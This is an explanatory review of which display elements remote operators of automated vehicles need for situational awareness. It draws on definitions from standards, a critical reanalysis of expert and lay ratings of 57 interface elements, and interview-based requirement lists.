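# Situational awareness for remote operators of automated vehicles: which display elements matter

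## What remote operators do and what they must perceive through a screen

A remote operator drives, assists or monitors an automated vehicle from outside it over a data link. Companies use remote operators because automated vehicles still meet situations their software cannot resolve, and a driverless vehicle may carry nobody who could drive. The operator perceives the road only through a workstation, which shows video from the vehicle's cameras and, on or around the video, display elements such as the speed, a map or the video delay. Researchers have not settled which of these elements an operator needs, and the answer may depend on the job.

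Roadworks are a typical case. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which describes how the American robotaxi company's staff help its cars, gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. Suppose the car stops there and sends a request. An operator in an office, who was busy with another car until a moment ago, sees cones, a parked excavator and part of a temporary sign. Before answering, the operator has to find out what closes the lane, whether the temporary sign overrides the permanent one, whether the man in the yellow jacket at the edge of the frame is waving traffic through, and whether the picture is current or two seconds old. Someone in the driver's seat would be able to settle most of this by looking around and opening the window.

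*The Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Nick and Deml, 2025) lists construction zones among the problems that remote assistance can solve. These zones are still hard for the vehicles to handle on their own. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had driven into work zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

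### Who controls the vehicle

In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, often with a wheel and pedals. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and the operator helps where its software falls short, for instance by answering a question, giving permission to proceed or providing a path around an obstacle. In remote monitoring, the operator watches one vehicle or a fleet without controlling it, ready to step in or to alert someone who can.

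Much of the literature takes its wording from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). Its central term, the "dynamic driving task", means all the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. SAE International defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all of" this task by a remote driver, who can also overrule the automation. It defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. The automation still performs the complete driving task throughout.

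The standard gives two examples of assistance. In one, a vehicle cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a new path. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to continue. The assistant does not operate the brakes, but if the bag is not empty, the vehicle may well follow the instruction and drive over whatever is inside. Assistants need less continuous information than drivers do, but not necessarily less accurate information.

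Standards bodies agree less on how to classify monitoring. SAE International treats it as a general function that a human or a machine can perform, and its list of human roles (driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher, remote assistant) has no separate entry for a remote monitor. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts any monitoring of the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, so a person who only watches but is ready to press a stop button is a remote driver. Its previous definition, from March 2022, followed the SAE wording.

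The line between driving and assisting is also in dispute. Waymo told a US senator that its assistants do not directly control the cars and only respond to specific requests, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman sees a case that a car asking for help drops from SAE Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. At Level 4 the car needs no human fallback, while at Level 2 a human driver must supervise the automation. If he is right, an assistant needs much of the information a driver needs, at least for those seconds.

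The same term can also mean different things in different studies. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) uses "teleoperation" to cover monitoring, assistance and driving, while SAE International avoids the word because authors use it inconsistently. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses "remote assistance" mostly for breakdown calls and passenger service, and classes drawing a path for a vehicle as "remote management".

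### Three levels of awareness

The operator at the roadworks has to build up what is usually called situational awareness. The most cited account comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, who divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their state into the near future. Mutzenich and colleagues apply these three levels to driving. Perception covers the presence and location of pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Comprehension includes how far away they are, which lane the vehicle needs and how the weather affects its safety. Projection covers the likelihood of a collision and the time left before a turn.

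Display elements can support each level of situational awareness. A box around the temporary speed limit sign helps with perception, since the operator may otherwise miss it among the cones. A line of text giving the reason for the stop helps with comprehension. Predictive displays help with projection and correct for delay by drawing where the vehicle or another road user is by now, or soon will be.

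Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* that remote operators must reach a lower level of situational awareness before a higher one. In their example, a pedestrian is crossing the vehicle's lane, and the operator has to see the pedestrian, understand that the pedestrian conflicts with the vehicle's goal of staying in lane, and foresee the collision before telling the vehicle to change lanes. A predicted path on the screen is therefore of little use to an operator who has not noticed the pedestrian.

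Operators seem to gain awareness faster when the vehicle gives a reason for its request. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, which Mutzenich and colleagues cite from Scholtz and others, operators took around 29 seconds to gain awareness when the vehicle reported that its planned course had failed. They took 162 seconds on average when it requested help without identifying a cause. The message probably does not account for the whole difference, because a problem the software cannot identify is likely to be harder for the human too. Even 29 seconds is a long time for a car to be stopped in a live lane.

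### What distance takes away

A forward camera shows a narrower view than a person in the vehicle could see by turning their head. The operator loses peripheral vision, and with it the early hint that something is approaching from the side. Extra cameras restore part of this view, but Linkov and Vanžura (2021) note in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that blind spots can remain between them.

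Depth is also harder to judge through a screen. People judge distance partly from motion parallax, the way near things shift against far things as the viewer moves. Mutzenich and colleagues note that a forward camera view provides less of it and that poorer image quality removes further cues. In older work that Schrank and colleagues cite, people who had only a video feed did badly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. At the roadworks, the loss of depth cues makes it harder to judge whether the gap between the cones and the kerb is wide enough for the car.

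Remote drivers also lack the physical cues of driving. They cannot feel their speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, Linkov and Vanžura write, and they do not hear engine noise that might reveal a fault. Any sound they do receive is of reduced quality and competes with the noise of the control room. A driver in the car uses the speedometer to check an impression of speed, but a remote driver may have no other dependable source and would probably check the readout repeatedly. A remote assistant whose vehicle is stationary loses much less, though hearing a siren or a shout from a site worker would help both kinds of operator.

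Remote operators also see events late. Latency is the time between an event at the vehicle and its appearance to the operator, though the word can also include the time for a command to return to the vehicle and for the vehicle to respond. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American operations centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. The same delay is almost harmless when the car is stationary, since a pedestrian at walking pace moves some 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. Mutzenich and colleagues repeat an industry figure of 50 milliseconds as the point beyond which the picture is too old for useful interaction, but this limit can only sensibly apply to remote driving. Published latencies also need to be read with care,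 because the camera, the video encoder and the screen each add to the transmission time.

Network quality is the state of the data link, such as its signal strength, bandwidth and stability. It differs from latency, since a link can be fast but unstable, or slow but steady. Operators can use a latency figure to judge how old the current picture is, and a falling signal as a warning that the picture may soon blur or freeze. A freeze can be hard to notice because a frozen image of an empty lane looks the same as a live one.

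Finally, remote operators don't know what happened before the call. Endsley describes awareness as something a person builds up during a task, but a remote operator, as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, "drops in" to a scene with no prior exposure and starts from nothing. The times they collect for ordinary driving suggest how long it can take to catch up. People who watched clips of a three-lane road needed between 7 and 20 seconds to reproduce the traffic layout, and 20 seconds or more to judge the relative speeds of the other cars. Drivers who had been playing on a tablet took 5 to 8 seconds to take back control, even though they were already sitting in the car, whereas a remote operator hasn't yet seen the street. Waymo says its workstation lets agents rewind the camera feeds so that they can see how the cones and the excavator came into view.

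Remote operators lose some of the information a driver in the vehicle would have, but they may know some things better. Cameras and other sensors can cover directions and distances that a driver's eyes do not, and a fleet can share what one vehicle has found with the others. Display elements serve both to give the operator this extra information and to make up for what is lost.

### Five phases of an intervention

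What an operator needs to know changes during an intervention. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) divides an intervention into five phases: self-driving, transition to the operator, operation, transition back, and self-driving again. The researchers asked nine experts to fill in who does what in each phase, with five imagining remote driving and four imagining remote assistance. The researchers set the phases themselves rather than deriving them from observations of operators at work.

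Taken together, the experts' answers describe remote driving as a sequence. At first, the vehicle drives itself and sends data while the operator waits or does something else, such as watching the fleet. One expert thought this other work was necessary for the business to be profitable. When the vehicle detects a problem, it notifies the operator and meanwhile brings itself to a safe state. The operator assesses the situation, takes over, chooses one of the available forms of control, and sends commands. The vehicle checks and executes them, and may intervene. Once past the problem, the operator guides the vehicle back to a safe state and requests self-driving. The vehicle checks whether it can drive itself, approves the request, and continues, while the operator watches for a while longer.

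During the first phase, an operator with ten vehicles probably wants to know which of them are in trouble, not the steering angle of each. During the takeover (the transition to the operator, up to the first command), the operator needs to know why the vehicle requested help, where it is and what has just happened. While driving remotely, the operator needs constant information about speed, surroundings and delay. In the transition back, the operator most needs to know who has control, because the vehicle could be left without a driver if each side believes the other is driving. One of the experts insisted that the vehicle must tell the operator when self-driving is available again. A screen that showed everything throughout would meet all of these needs but would be cluttered, so Wolf and colleagues had their experts rate 57 display elements separately for each phase.

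### Families of display elements

The elements fall into six families, which the roadworks case can illustrate.

| Family | Typical elements | A question it answers at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | Speed, steering angle, turn signals, faults, who has control | Is the car stationary, and is anything wrong with it? |
| Connection | Latency, signal strength, bandwidth, frozen-picture warning | Is this picture live? |
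| Environment | Signs, traffic lights, detected objects, rear view, weather | What blocks the lane, and which limit applies? |
| Prediction | Predictive display, planned path of the automation, expected movement of others | Will the car clear the cones? |
| Routing | Map, position, destination, next turn, closures | Is there another way round? |
| Communication | Text of the request, voice link to passengers, contact with police or site staff | Why did the car ask, and can someone there confirm? |

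The categories are not sharply separated. A planned path belongs to prediction when it is drawn on the road and to routing when it is drawn on a city map.

Designers can present many items of the environment family through either highlighting or abstraction. Suppose the sign for a temporary limit of 30 at the roadworks stands at an angle behind a fence. Highlighting marks the sign within the video, for example with a coloured outline. The operator sees the sign next to the lane it governs, with any supplementary plate beneath it, but still has to read it from the camera image, and the outline does not help if compression has smeared the digits. Abstraction shows a clean symbol of a 30 sign, perhaps at a fixed place beside the speed readout. The symbol is legible in any picture quality and can stay on the screen after the car has passed the sign, but it does not show where the sign stood or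 which road it was meant for.

Abstraction also makes the operator depend more on the vehicle's recognition software. Mutzenich and colleagues report that in Move_UK, a British trial, the probability of detecting some road signs was below 80 percent, mainly because of the signs' position or angle or because plants or street furniture hid them. The absence of a symbol is therefore weak evidence that there is no sign. They add that an automated system may also apply a sign on a parallel road to its own road. Such errors are likely with temporary signs at roadworks, which are often badly placed, and roadworks are also where vehicles call for help. Companies still use abstraction, usually alongside camera images. According to Wolf and colleagues, the interfaces of Cruise, Motional and Zoox show a simplified model of the road and the detected objects next to several video streams, and Motional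 draws traffic lights on the map.

### Measuring awareness, workload and usability

The most direct way to test awareness is to stop the task and ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions, such as how fast the vehicle was going or where the cyclist was. Blanking the screen is essential because a visible image can hide differences in awareness. In one experiment that Linkov and Vanžura review, experienced drivers answered better than novices when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed visible. For remote drivers, Linkov and Vanžura propose asking about things a driver would normally feel, such as the slope of the road, and about the quality of the transmission.

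SAGAT, which freezes the task to question the operator, cannot be used on a public road. Critics also object that the freezes disrupt the task, although Endsley's review of the studies found no harm to performance. A related method, SPAM, asks the questions while the task continues. Eye trackers are less disruptive and record where a person looked. This is some guide to awareness, since gaze has predicted SAGAT scores, but a person can look straight at a sign and not take it in.

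People use the NASA-TLX questionnaire to rate how demanding a task was on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration, and their own performance. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, each rated on five grades of agreement. The ratings convert to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. A high score means that people found the system easy to use, but they may still have overlooked a pedestrian while using it.

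Self-ratings of awareness have a similar weakness. Endsley found that they do not correlate with measures such as SAGAT, and concluded that they reflect people's confidence in their awareness. She considered low awareness with high confidence especially dangerous. Schrank and colleagues conclude that the 34 participants who tried their assistance workplace obtained sufficient awareness, but their hypothesis about awareness concerned the participants' own ratings, which may show only how confident they were.

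An expert's rating of a display element's importance is only indirect evidence of its effect on awareness. An expert may mark a latency figure as "necessary" when nobody has tested whether operators who see it know more about the road than operators who do not. Experience with remote vehicles makes the expert's opinion worth considering, but people can ask for elements they would never look at, or leave out ones they use without noticing. Rating elements one at a time also does not test how operators use them when twenty share a screen. To measure the figure's effect on awareness, an experimenter would have to show one group a roadworks scene with the figure and another group the same scene without it, freeze the scene, and ask both groups how old the picture was and where the man in the yellow jacket had gone.

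## How nine experts rated 57 display elements

Expert ratings are weak evidence about awareness, but they can cover far more display elements than a single experiment could test. Wolf and colleagues collected ratings for both remote driving and remote assistance, and for each of the five phases of an intervention. Earlier lists of requirements, such as Graf and Hussmann's from 2020, covered only remote driving.

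The researchers reviewed more than 60 existing interfaces from remote operation and ordinary cars, and sorted their contents into 57 elements. The list resembles a car dashboard, with 24 elements describing the vehicle itself, including oil temperature, engine revs and window heating. Eight concern the environment, six communication, five prediction, five routing, and four the state of the system and its data link. The other five cover who has control, what form that control takes, how well the operator's commands are working, how confident the automation is, and how it explains itself.

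Each of the nine experts had worked on remote operation for at least a year, six of them for three years or more. Two were chief executives, three were researchers, and four were engineers or product managers. Seven had operated a remote-controlled vehicle, not counting toys. None worked as a remote operator, so the ratings come from people who develop, study or sell these systems.

The experts imagined being responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles that occasionally needed help. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to remote driving and four to remote assistance, regardless of their specialities. Each expert then rated every element 0 (irrelevant), 1 (nice to have but not necessary) or 2 (necessary) in each phase, for a total of 285 ratings per person.

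Two features of the task affect how the ratings should be interpreted. First, the experts judged only whether an element should be on the screen permanently, and brief warnings were excluded. Tyre pressure averaged 0.25 for assistance and no more than 0.40 for driving, but the experts may still have wanted an alert about a flat tyre. Second, the items for obstacles, signs and traffic lights each combined highlighting and abstraction. An expert who wanted a box around the sign in the video would have given the same answer as one who wanted a clean symbol beside the speed readout.

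### The steps of an intervention

Before rating the display elements, the experts wrote down what the vehicle and the operator do in each phase. The four assistance experts described a start much like that of remote driving. All four wrote that the vehicle notifies the operator, and three wrote that it also brings itself to a safe state. The operator checks the notification, connects, assesses the situation and requests or accepts control.

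After that the two jobs differ. Three of the four assistance experts had the operator plan a path for the vehicle, and two had the operator confirm the path before the vehicle follows it. One suggested that the path could include a point where the vehicle goes back to driving itself. The assistance ratings therefore come mostly from experts who had path planning in mind. An operator who only has to confirm that a bag on the road is empty may need less information.

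Wolf and colleagues merged the two accounts into a twelve-step sequence that largely follows the course of remote driving already described. The operator connects and assesses the situation in the third step, takes over in the fourth, and chooses between remote driving and remote assistance only in the sixth. The choice is limited to the forms of control that the vehicle offers.

The experts did not fully settle how the vehicle should hand control to the operator or take it back. Once connected, the operator could ask for control, or the vehicle could switch over by itself and wait for commands. To return control, the operator could request self-driving, the vehicle could offer it, or the change could happen automatically. The handover to the operator usually starts from a safe state, probably a standstill, and Wolf and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored handing over a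 moving vehicle. The experts wanted a standard process and rated its importance for the industry at 4.7 out of 5, although one warned that overly detailed government rules could hinder development.

### What each group wanted on the screen

The table gives the mean ratings for eleven elements during takeover and during operation (the driving or assisting itself).

| Element | Takeover: assistance | Takeover: driving | Operation: assistance | Operation: driving |
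|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Predicted path of the vehicle | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Obstacles, highlighted or abstracted | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Traffic signs, highlighted or abstracted | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Traffic lights, highlighted or abstracted | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Road users, highlighted | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
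| Latency | 0.75 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Network quality | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Map | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Route | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

An element has a mean of 2.00 only if every expert in the group called it necessary. Everyone in the assistance group called four elements necessary during operation: the video, the speed, who has control, and which form of control is active. Everyone in the driving group called nine necessary: the video, the speed, the steering angle, the turn signals, the hazard lights, the vehicle's predicted path, the sound outside, the sound in the cabin, and the microphone for talking to the cabin.

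Most of the driving group's additions suit remote driving. Remote assistants can leave the steering and indicators to the vehicle, but remote drivers need to know which way the front wheels point, because they cannot feel it, and whether the indicator is still on, because they have to switch it off themselves.

During operation, the assistance group rated some elements higher than the driving group did, including the predicted position of other road users (1.50 against 0.80), a predicted collision (1.75 against 1.40) and further sensor images, such as the picture from a laser scanner (1.50 against 1.00). One possible reason is that an assistant who draws a path has to judge in advance who will be in the way when the vehicle gets there, while a driver can correct the course from moment to moment. However, the experts gave no reasons for these scores, and the groups were small.

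Neither group rated the automation's explanations very highly. The driving group gave "explanation" 1.40 during takeover and 0.60 during operation, and the assistance group gave it 0.50 in every phase. These ratings seem to conflict with the field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues cite, in which operators gained awareness much faster when the vehicle reported its problem. The study excluded brief messages, which may explain some of the difference. An operator may need to read the reason for a stop only once, so a low rating for showing it permanently does not mean that the message is unimportant.

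### The gap is widest during takeover

Wolf and colleagues report that the driving group's ratings were 0.22 higher on average. Averaging the differences over all 57 elements by phase gives 0.41 for takeover, 0.31 for the transition back, 0.14 for operation, and 0.11 for the two self-driving phases. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about what an operator needs during takeover and the transition back.

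Traffic signs follow this pattern. During takeover, the driving group rated highlighting or abstracting them at 1.60 and the assistance group at 0.75. During operation, the ratings were 1.40 and 1.25. The gap for obstacles shrank from 1.05 to 0.10. The gaps for lights and road users also shrank, but only to about 0.4. Wolf and colleagues suggest that remote drivers need more detailed situational awareness because they are directly responsible for the driving task. This would explain why the driving group's ratings were generally higher, but not why the two groups nearly agreed about signs and obstacles during operation, when the remote driver's responsibility is greatest.

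A difference in timing could explain this better. The steps the experts wrote down suggest that the two groups placed scene assessment in different phases. Two driving experts listed "assess situation" under takeover, and none listed it under operation. The assistance experts mentioned it twice under takeover and twice under operation. An expert who considers assessing the scene part of the assistance itself will want the signs marked then and see less need for it earlier.

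Comparing each group's highest rating for an element in any phase removes some of this effect. Signs then score 1.60 for driving and 1.25 for assistance, and obstacles score 1.80 and 1.50. These gaps of 0.35 and 0.30 are much smaller than the gaps at takeover. Lights and road users still differ by 0.60 and 0.65, so timing cannot fully explain those differences. The two groups barely differ on latency and network quality, where their highest ratings were all 1.50 or 1.60.

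The order of the twelve steps is another reason not to design two different takeover screens from these numbers. In a control room that offers both driving and assisting, an operator who has just connected does not yet know which of the two they will do. A screen that marked the signs only for remote drivers could not mark them until the operator had chosen, even though the signs might help the operator choose.

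Wolf and colleagues conclude that map, route and trip information matters more for remote assistance than for remote driving. The ratings support this during operation, when the assistance group rated these elements 0.90 to 0.95 higher. During takeover, however, both groups gave the route and trip information (such as the arrival time and remaining distance) the same ratings, and their map ratings differed by only 0.05. The driving group's mean rating for the map fell from 1.20 during takeover to 0.80 during operation. The group still rated the next turn at 1.60, so its members apparently preferred a direction arrow to a map that they would have to read while steering.

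The phases may also be less distinct than the design suggests. Both groups gave every element the same mean in the last self-driving phase as in the first. The assistance group also gave every element the same mean in both transitions, except for "who has control", which rose from 1.75 at takeover to 2.00 in the transition back to self-driving. The experts may have thought through two or three states of the screen and reused those ratings for the matching phases.

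### How much nine people can establish

If one expert changes a rating by one step, the group's mean shifts by 0.25 with four raters and by 0.20 with five. The groups differed by 0.15 on signs during operation, so if one assistance expert had given a 2 instead of a 1, that group's mean would have risen to 1.50 and the order would have reversed. The same is true of obstacles, latency and network quality during operation, where the gap was 0.10. For three elements, the assistance means are multiples of one third, such as 1.33 for overall system status. This implies that only three people rated them, so a one-step change would shift those means by 0.33.

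The takeover gaps are harder to dismiss, but they too could be due to chance. For signs, the four assistance ratings add up to 3 points and the five driving ratings to 8. Wolf and colleagues do not print the individual ratings, but the combination that most favours a real difference is 1, 1, 1 and 0 for assistance, and 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 for driving. These nine ratings can be split into a group of four and a group of five in 126 ways, and in 10 of them the group of four gets 3 points or fewer. With those ratings, chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 8 percent of the time.

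For obstacles and road users, the same best case gives about 3 percent. With 57 elements and several phases, some gaps of this size will turn up by chance, so these are less convincing than they would be if they had been the only comparisons. The same nine people also rated all four kinds of highlighting, and an expert who likes marked-up video will probably score all four highly, so the four results are not separate confirmations. Wolf and colleagues write that the two groups' assessments "do not differ significantly" overall.

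Researchers who develop questionnaires have a stricter rule for small panels. In a method that goes back to Lawshe (1975), experts sort items into three similar grades, and the researcher calculates a content validity ratio, which is the number who chose "essential" minus half the panel, divided by half the panel. For five raters, *Content Validity of MELLE Instrument for Malaysian ESL Learners Using CVR Method* lists a critical value of 0.877. Four votes out of five give 0.60, so an item passes only if all five experts choose "essential". In the driving group, the nine elements with a mean of 2.00 during operation would pass, while signs, obstacles and latency would not. The listed values start at five raters. With four, even a unanimous vote would come up one time in sixteen if each expert tossed a coin. The rule tests whether agreement exceeds chance, and an element that fails it may still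 be useful.

Some of the driving group's higher scores may come from generous raters. The group gave mileage and energy consumption 0.40 in every phase, and the assistance group gave them 0. With five raters, a score of 0.40 takes only one "necessary" rating or two "nice to have" ratings. A remote driver has no obvious need for an odometer, so this difference probably has nothing to do with the job, yet it is larger than the average gap of 0.22.

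The experts also came from different industries. Some worked on passenger transport and others on logistics, where vehicles often carry goods around closed sites. Wolf and colleagues assigned the roles at random, and they suspect that one industry dominated a group as a result. The driving group unanimously called cabin sound and the cabin microphone necessary during operation, while the assistance group rated both at 0.75. Yet an operator would probably need them more for a robotaxi with a frightened passenger than for an empty truck, whether driving or assisting. The same imbalance could explain why the driving group rated a display of occupied seats at 1.60 during takeover, against 0.50 for the assistance group.

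Random assignment prevents the researchers from picking favourable groups, but it does not reliably balance groups drawn from only nine people. Wolf and colleagues propose using a larger panel or distributing experts evenly by experience. Asking every expert to rate both roles would also have helped, because each expert's industry and generosity in scoring would then have affected both sets of scores.

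Where the two groups agree, pooling their ratings gives a firmer result than comparing them, because one expert changing a rating by one step moves the mean of all nine by only 0.11. During operation, the vehicle's predicted path averages 1.89. Obstacle marking, latency and network quality each average 1.56, signs 1.33, traffic lights 1.22 and road users 1.00. The experts therefore rated latency and network quality level with marked obstacles and somewhat above marked signs, whichever job they had in mind.

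### From ratings to a screen

Wolf and colleagues used the assistance group's ratings to design a click-through prototype. They included elements with a mean of at least 1.00 during operation, and describe these as the ones that every expert considered at least nice to have. A mean of 1.00 doesn't guarantee this, because two of the four experts could have called an element necessary (2) and the other two irrelevant (0). Even a mean of 1.50 can include a 0, if the other three ratings are 2. All four experts must have given at least a 1 only if the mean is 1.75 or higher. Seven elements reached that level: the video, the speed, who has control, the form of control, the vehicle's predicted path, a predicted collision and the map.

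Very few votes also decided whether some elements made the cut-off. Nine elements, including traffic lights, weather, hazard lights and open doors, scored exactly 1.00, and any of them would have been excluded if one expert had scored it one step lower. Highlighted road users scored 0.75, and one more point would have included them. The design would then have called for marking the man in the yellow jacket at the roadworks.

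Of the 57 elements, 35 passed. The researchers then left out six that did not suit their test scene or duplicated others, so the finished screen had 29. For example, the scene had no traffic lights or moving road users, and collisions could not occur because the pictures were fixed. Wolf and colleagues write that the ratings cut the list by more than half, but the ratings removed 22 elements, and even with the six left out later, the total cut was just under half.

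They did not build a screen for remote driving, but the same rule would have given it 38 elements, including highlighted road users, cabin sound and the charge or fuel level, but no map, route or trip information. A designer would probably hesitate to leave out the map for an operator who has to find a way around a closed street. However, the experts rated the elements for normal operation in general, so their averages do not capture special cases such as detours.

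### The same elements sorted by 36 laypeople

Wolf and colleagues then asked 36 people with no experience of remote operation to try the prototype online. Their average age was 26. All but one had a driving licence, and 32 were men. They watched a vehicle drive itself through an American neighbourhood until it sent a request for help, and then guided it by clicking on the road in a series of photographs that covered about 50 metres. They did this once with a screen that stayed the same and once with one that changed between phases. Afterwards they sorted 29 cards, one for each element, into the experts' three categories.

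| Element | Four assistance experts | 36 laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Obstacles, highlighted or abstracted | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Traffic signs, highlighted or abstracted | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Open doors | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Gear | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Latency | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Network quality | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Trip information | 1.50 | 0.81 |
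| Outside sound | 1.50 | 0.64 |

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the larger sample largely confirms the experts' assessments. The figures support this only in part. For 12 of the 29 elements, the two means differ by at most 0.25, which is how far the experts' mean moves when one expert changes a rating by one step. Across all 29, the correlation between the experts' and laypeople's ratings is about 0.38, which is modest. The cards left out every element that the experts had rated below 1.00, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Agreement might have looked better on the full list, since laypeople would presumably also have given low ratings to elements such as oil temperature.

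The comparison is imprecise despite the size of the lay sample, because the expert group has only four people. Laypeople rated signs 0.31 higher than the experts did, but if one expert had given signs one more point, the difference would have been 0.06. The differences for latency and network quality are 0.50 and 0.58, so closing them would take a change of two or three points in the experts' ratings. The driving experts also rated both at 1.60 during operation, which makes it less likely that one or two enthusiasts in the assistance group produced the difference.

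The researchers suggest that lay participants rated latency, network quality, maps and communication low because they did not have to interact with these elements and the prototype was not connected to a vehicle. The pictures could not freeze or arrive late, so participants who had never steered with a delayed picture had little reason to want a latency figure. Nobody in the cabin could call for help, and a drive of 50 metres did not require a map.

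The explanation is plausible for those elements, but it does not seem to fit others. The prototype had no opening doors, gears or parking brake, and participants did not need to know about any of them to click on the road. Yet laypeople rated all three higher than the experts did. Open doors, for example, received 1.50 from laypeople and 1.00 from experts. Laypeople also rated speed (1.97) above the camera picture (1.75), although they needed the picture to do the task and had no real speed to control.

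Familiarity with ordinary cars may explain much of this. Licensed drivers know the speedometer, the gear display and the warning light for an open door, and may assume that a remote operator needs them too. An ordinary dashboard has no display for latency, network quality or who has control, and laypeople rated the last of these 1.47, against the experts' 2.00. Familiarity does not explain the result for the map, because most drivers know navigation screens well and the laypeople still rated it 0.61 lower. The better explanation is that they had nothing to use the map for. Wolf and colleagues also name inexperience as a possible cause of the differences.

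A later laboratory study supports the idea that people rate an element low when the task does not need it. Nick, Käppler and Deml (2026), in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, had 18 potential operators solve six recorded traffic situations as remote assistants. They classified an obstacle, drew a path or set waypoints on a touchscreen, while a separate dashboard showed a map and vehicle data that never changed. All 18 rated the relevance of the front view 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The side mirrors averaged 5.00, speed 2.61, sensor information 2.39, the map 1.72 and passenger information 1.18. The researchers note that no sensor failed during the test and no situation required the passenger information.

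The two studies agree that a map has little value when nobody has to use it, but they disagree about speed. The laypeople in Munich considered speed almost indispensable and the participants in Karlsruhe considered it fairly unimportant, although neither group controlled a moving vehicle. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. Someone who reads "vehicle speed" on a card is likely to think about vehicles in general, whereas someone asked about the relevance of what they have just seen is likely to think about the task. Nick and colleagues report no separate rating for latency or network quality, so their study cannot show whether laypeople undervalue these.

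Many interface evaluations in this field rely on static mock-ups, miniature vehicles or simulation. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), which reports a test with a full-size vehicle and 18 people, criticises this practice. Wolf and colleagues also call for a study with a real vehicle and real transmission delays. Such a study could have the same people sort the cards twice, once after driving on a good connection and once after the picture has lagged or frozen. If the missing connection explains the low ratings, the ratings for latency and network quality should rise after the second drive, while those for open doors and gear should not change.

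## Interviews and card sorting with engineers and working remote drivers

People who rate a list of display elements cannot add ones that are missing. Wolf and colleagues compiled their 57 elements from existing interfaces, so they could easily have missed a need that no designer had yet met. In an open interview, participants name the elements themselves. But working remote drivers are hard to recruit, because few people drive cars remotely for a living and most of them work for young companies that guard their methods. Some researchers have interviewed engineers instead.

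### Eighty requirements from the car industry

In 2020, Gaetano Graf and Heinrich Hussmann published a list of requirements from interviews with 18 IT professionals in the car industry. The interviews took place in a driving simulator with an ultra-wide screen, a gaming steering wheel and pedals. The participants imagined that an automated vehicle had asked for help and that they had to drive it to a safe position.

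While the screen was still dark, the interviewers asked the participants what they expected to see, so the participants could not simply name what was in front of them. Three overlapping camera views covering 180 degrees then appeared, and the participants described the scene and the functions they wanted. They drove the simulated vehicle along a route with turn-by-turn instructions and talked about their concerns afterwards.

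After removing duplicates, Graf and Hussmann had 80 requirements in twelve categories. Many are familiar, such as speed, steering angle, signal strength and the weather. Participants also wanted to know things a car's dashboard doesn't show, such as what an obstacle is made of, how many sensors have detected it, how reliable those sensors are, whether the signal is getting stronger or weaker, and how long the task will take. An operator at the roadworks, for example, might well want to know whether the dark patch between the cones is water or a steel plate.

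Interviews like these add requirements to a list but give no basis for removing any. Graf and Hussmann therefore ran a second study, in which ten people sorted the 80 requirements as cards. In an online call, the participants saw a scenario in which an obstacle blocked an automated vehicle at a four-way junction, with cars and pedestrians around it. Each person chose the information needed to drive the vehicle safely, assigned each item to a main screen in front of the operator or a second, horizontal screen below it, and rated the item from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (important). They explained their choices aloud as they worked.

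The result was a list of 20 requirements. The table gives the ratings for thirteen of them.

| Requirement | Top ratings (5) | Median | Placed on the main screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and obstacles | 8 of 10 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 360-degree view | 8 of 10 | 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Data from infrastructure | 5 of 9 | 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Potential for collision | 6 of 10 | 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Vehicle speed | 6 of 10 | 5 | 7 of 10 |
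| State of sensors other than cameras | 7 of 10 | 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Traffic rules | 4 of 10 | 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Vehicle position corrected for latency | 3 of 10 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
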